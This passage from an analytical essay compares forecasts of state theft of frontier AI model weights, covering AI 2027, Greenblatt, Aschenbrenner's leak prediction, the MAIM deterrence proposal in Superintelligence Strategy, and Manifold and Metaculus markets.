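Greenblatt and the scenario's writers therefore agree on how fast security improves but disagree about whether SL4 is enough. The writers think it is, at least for the few months that matter. Greenblatt expects a state to breach it, because by then the state will understand what the model is worth. At the first stage, he thinks a rival may not yet treat AI as a top priority, so a company with weak defences could keep its model because nobody seriously tried to steal it. At the last stage, he expects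 AI systems to help with security, although rivals might also try harder than ever.

His forecast is worrying for the leader. A thief could use the stolen models to build the next generation, so rivals would already have the means to develop superintelligence by the time security was good enough to protect it.

### How the predictions have held up

Early in 2026, AI Futures graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. AI Futures gave no grade for security levels, and it could not grade the weight theft, which the scenario sets in February 2027.

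If the events of AI 2027 unfolded at 65 percent of the scenario's speed from April 2025, China would steal Agent-2 in about February 2028, giving developers an extra year to improve their defences. But AI Futures found the leading American companies only zero to two months apart, while the scenario had imagined OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of the rest. A spy would therefore have several almost equally good targets, and the government could not protect the American lead by guarding a single company.

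#### Aschenbrenner's warning from 2024

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 24 months, by June 2026. He meant the methods that would take AI beyond training on internet text, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

Seven months into that period, DeepSeek released R1, a model it had taught to reason using reinforcement learning. A breakthrough of the kind he described did reach China within the time he predicted, but DeepSeek's engineers could have worked out the method from OpenAI's reasoning model, which was already on sale. The theft from OpenAI's internal communications and Linwei Ding's thefts from Google mostly took place before his prediction, and official accusations since then have mostly concerned distillation.

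The prediction therefore remains unconfirmed. A court case or a declassified report could confirm it, but outsiders have almost no way to refute it, because they would have to know that nobody had passed a secret to China in two years.

Aschenbrenner also expected American companies to be years ahead of everyone else if they kept their algorithms secret. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a forum post whose author used Anthropic's Claude for much of the research and drafting, graded his forecast of a lasting American advantage as wrong because open Chinese models were only three to six months behind. It did not grade the prediction about leaks. The author would reconsider if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

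That grade is too harsh on one point. Aschenbrenner wrote that the advantage would last unless the companies leaked their secrets. He expected a small gap if they did, so a small gap cannot show that he was wrong about leaks. People who think rivals catch up through their own research also expect a small gap. The small gap undermines only the claim that American companies had a large advantage and protected it.

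### Guarding against terrorists instead of superpowers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They reject the goal that Aschenbrenner and the SL5 Task Force pursue, because they think it implausible that a developer could protect its secrets from a superpower. They want security strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders who might publish the weights because they believe AI should be free.

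They argue that closing every route by which a superpower could steal weights could take years and would cripple the country that tried. They write that more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Excluding these researchers would send their skills abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated. They consider the public release of weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction a potentially greater danger than theft by a rival state, because nobody can take the weights back and a terrorist is far more likely than a state to use them.

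*AI 2027* suggests a possible reply to the concern that tight security would lose a company its talent. OpenBrain cuts off most of its researchers only after AI does most of their work, so the loss is fairly small. In Dean's forecast, the number of staff with access to key secrets falls from 2,000 to 300 in four months. Whether tight security would ruin a leader therefore depends on when it starts. In 2025, a leader would have lost people it could not replace. A company with automated researchers could manage without those people more easily, but by then spies might already have stolen the model that automated the research.

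Hendrycks and his co-authors also doubt that a large lead is worth trying to keep. They describe a situation modelled on nuclear deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country seems about to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, first covertly and then, if necessary, with open cyber attacks or strikes on data centres. Their example escalation ladder puts weight theft on the same step as covert interference with training, above ordinary spying and below open sabotage. On this view, a leader could protect its weights perfectly and still lose its lead, and trying to protect them might provoke an attack.

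The argument depends on sabotage being easy. The ten people in Dean's second poll were less sure that it is easy by cyber attack. They thought American AI would need to handle hacking tasks about 23 times as long as Chinese AI could for sabotage to extend the American lead by a month within three months. Near-equal rivals would not have such an advantage. But the poll did not ask about missiles, and the MAIM proposal says above-ground data centres cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles.

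### Which forecasts give a probability

On Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models…* stood at 41 percent in May 2026. The question covers Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the answer is yes only if one of them discloses before 2027 that it believes a cyber attack took its proprietary weights. Only 36 people had traded. A trading bot that estimated the chance at 18 percent moved the price from about 43 to 40 percent with one small bet of 78 units.

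Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* (2025) stood at 50 percent with three traders, which provides almost no information. Its author argues that Russia has more reason than most countries to steal a finished model, because it makes no AI chips and could run copies on the few it imports. Metaculus's *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…* covers any theft or leak before 2030, but had only six forecasters in December 2024.

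| Forecast | Event | How likely |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* and Dean | China steals the best American model in February 2027 | Part of the story, with no probability |
| Berkeley workshop, 2024 | A state steals American frontier weights before 2030 | 21 of 27 people thought it most likely |
| Greenblatt | States steal models up to the level of top experts | "Likely" and "probably", with no figures |
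| *Situational Awareness* | Key breakthroughs leak to China by mid-2026 | Stated as a certainty |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A superpower gets past any practical defence | Treated as the default, with no probability |
| Manifold | A major company discloses a theft before 2027 | 41 percent, from 36 traders |

Manifold's is the only percentage in the table that comes close to a forecast of theft. It is the chance that a company loses its weights, finds out, and admits it publicly, so the chance of theft alone must be higher. If the theft in *AI 2027* happened exactly as written, the company would tell the White House but might never tell anyone else, in which case the market would resolve to no.
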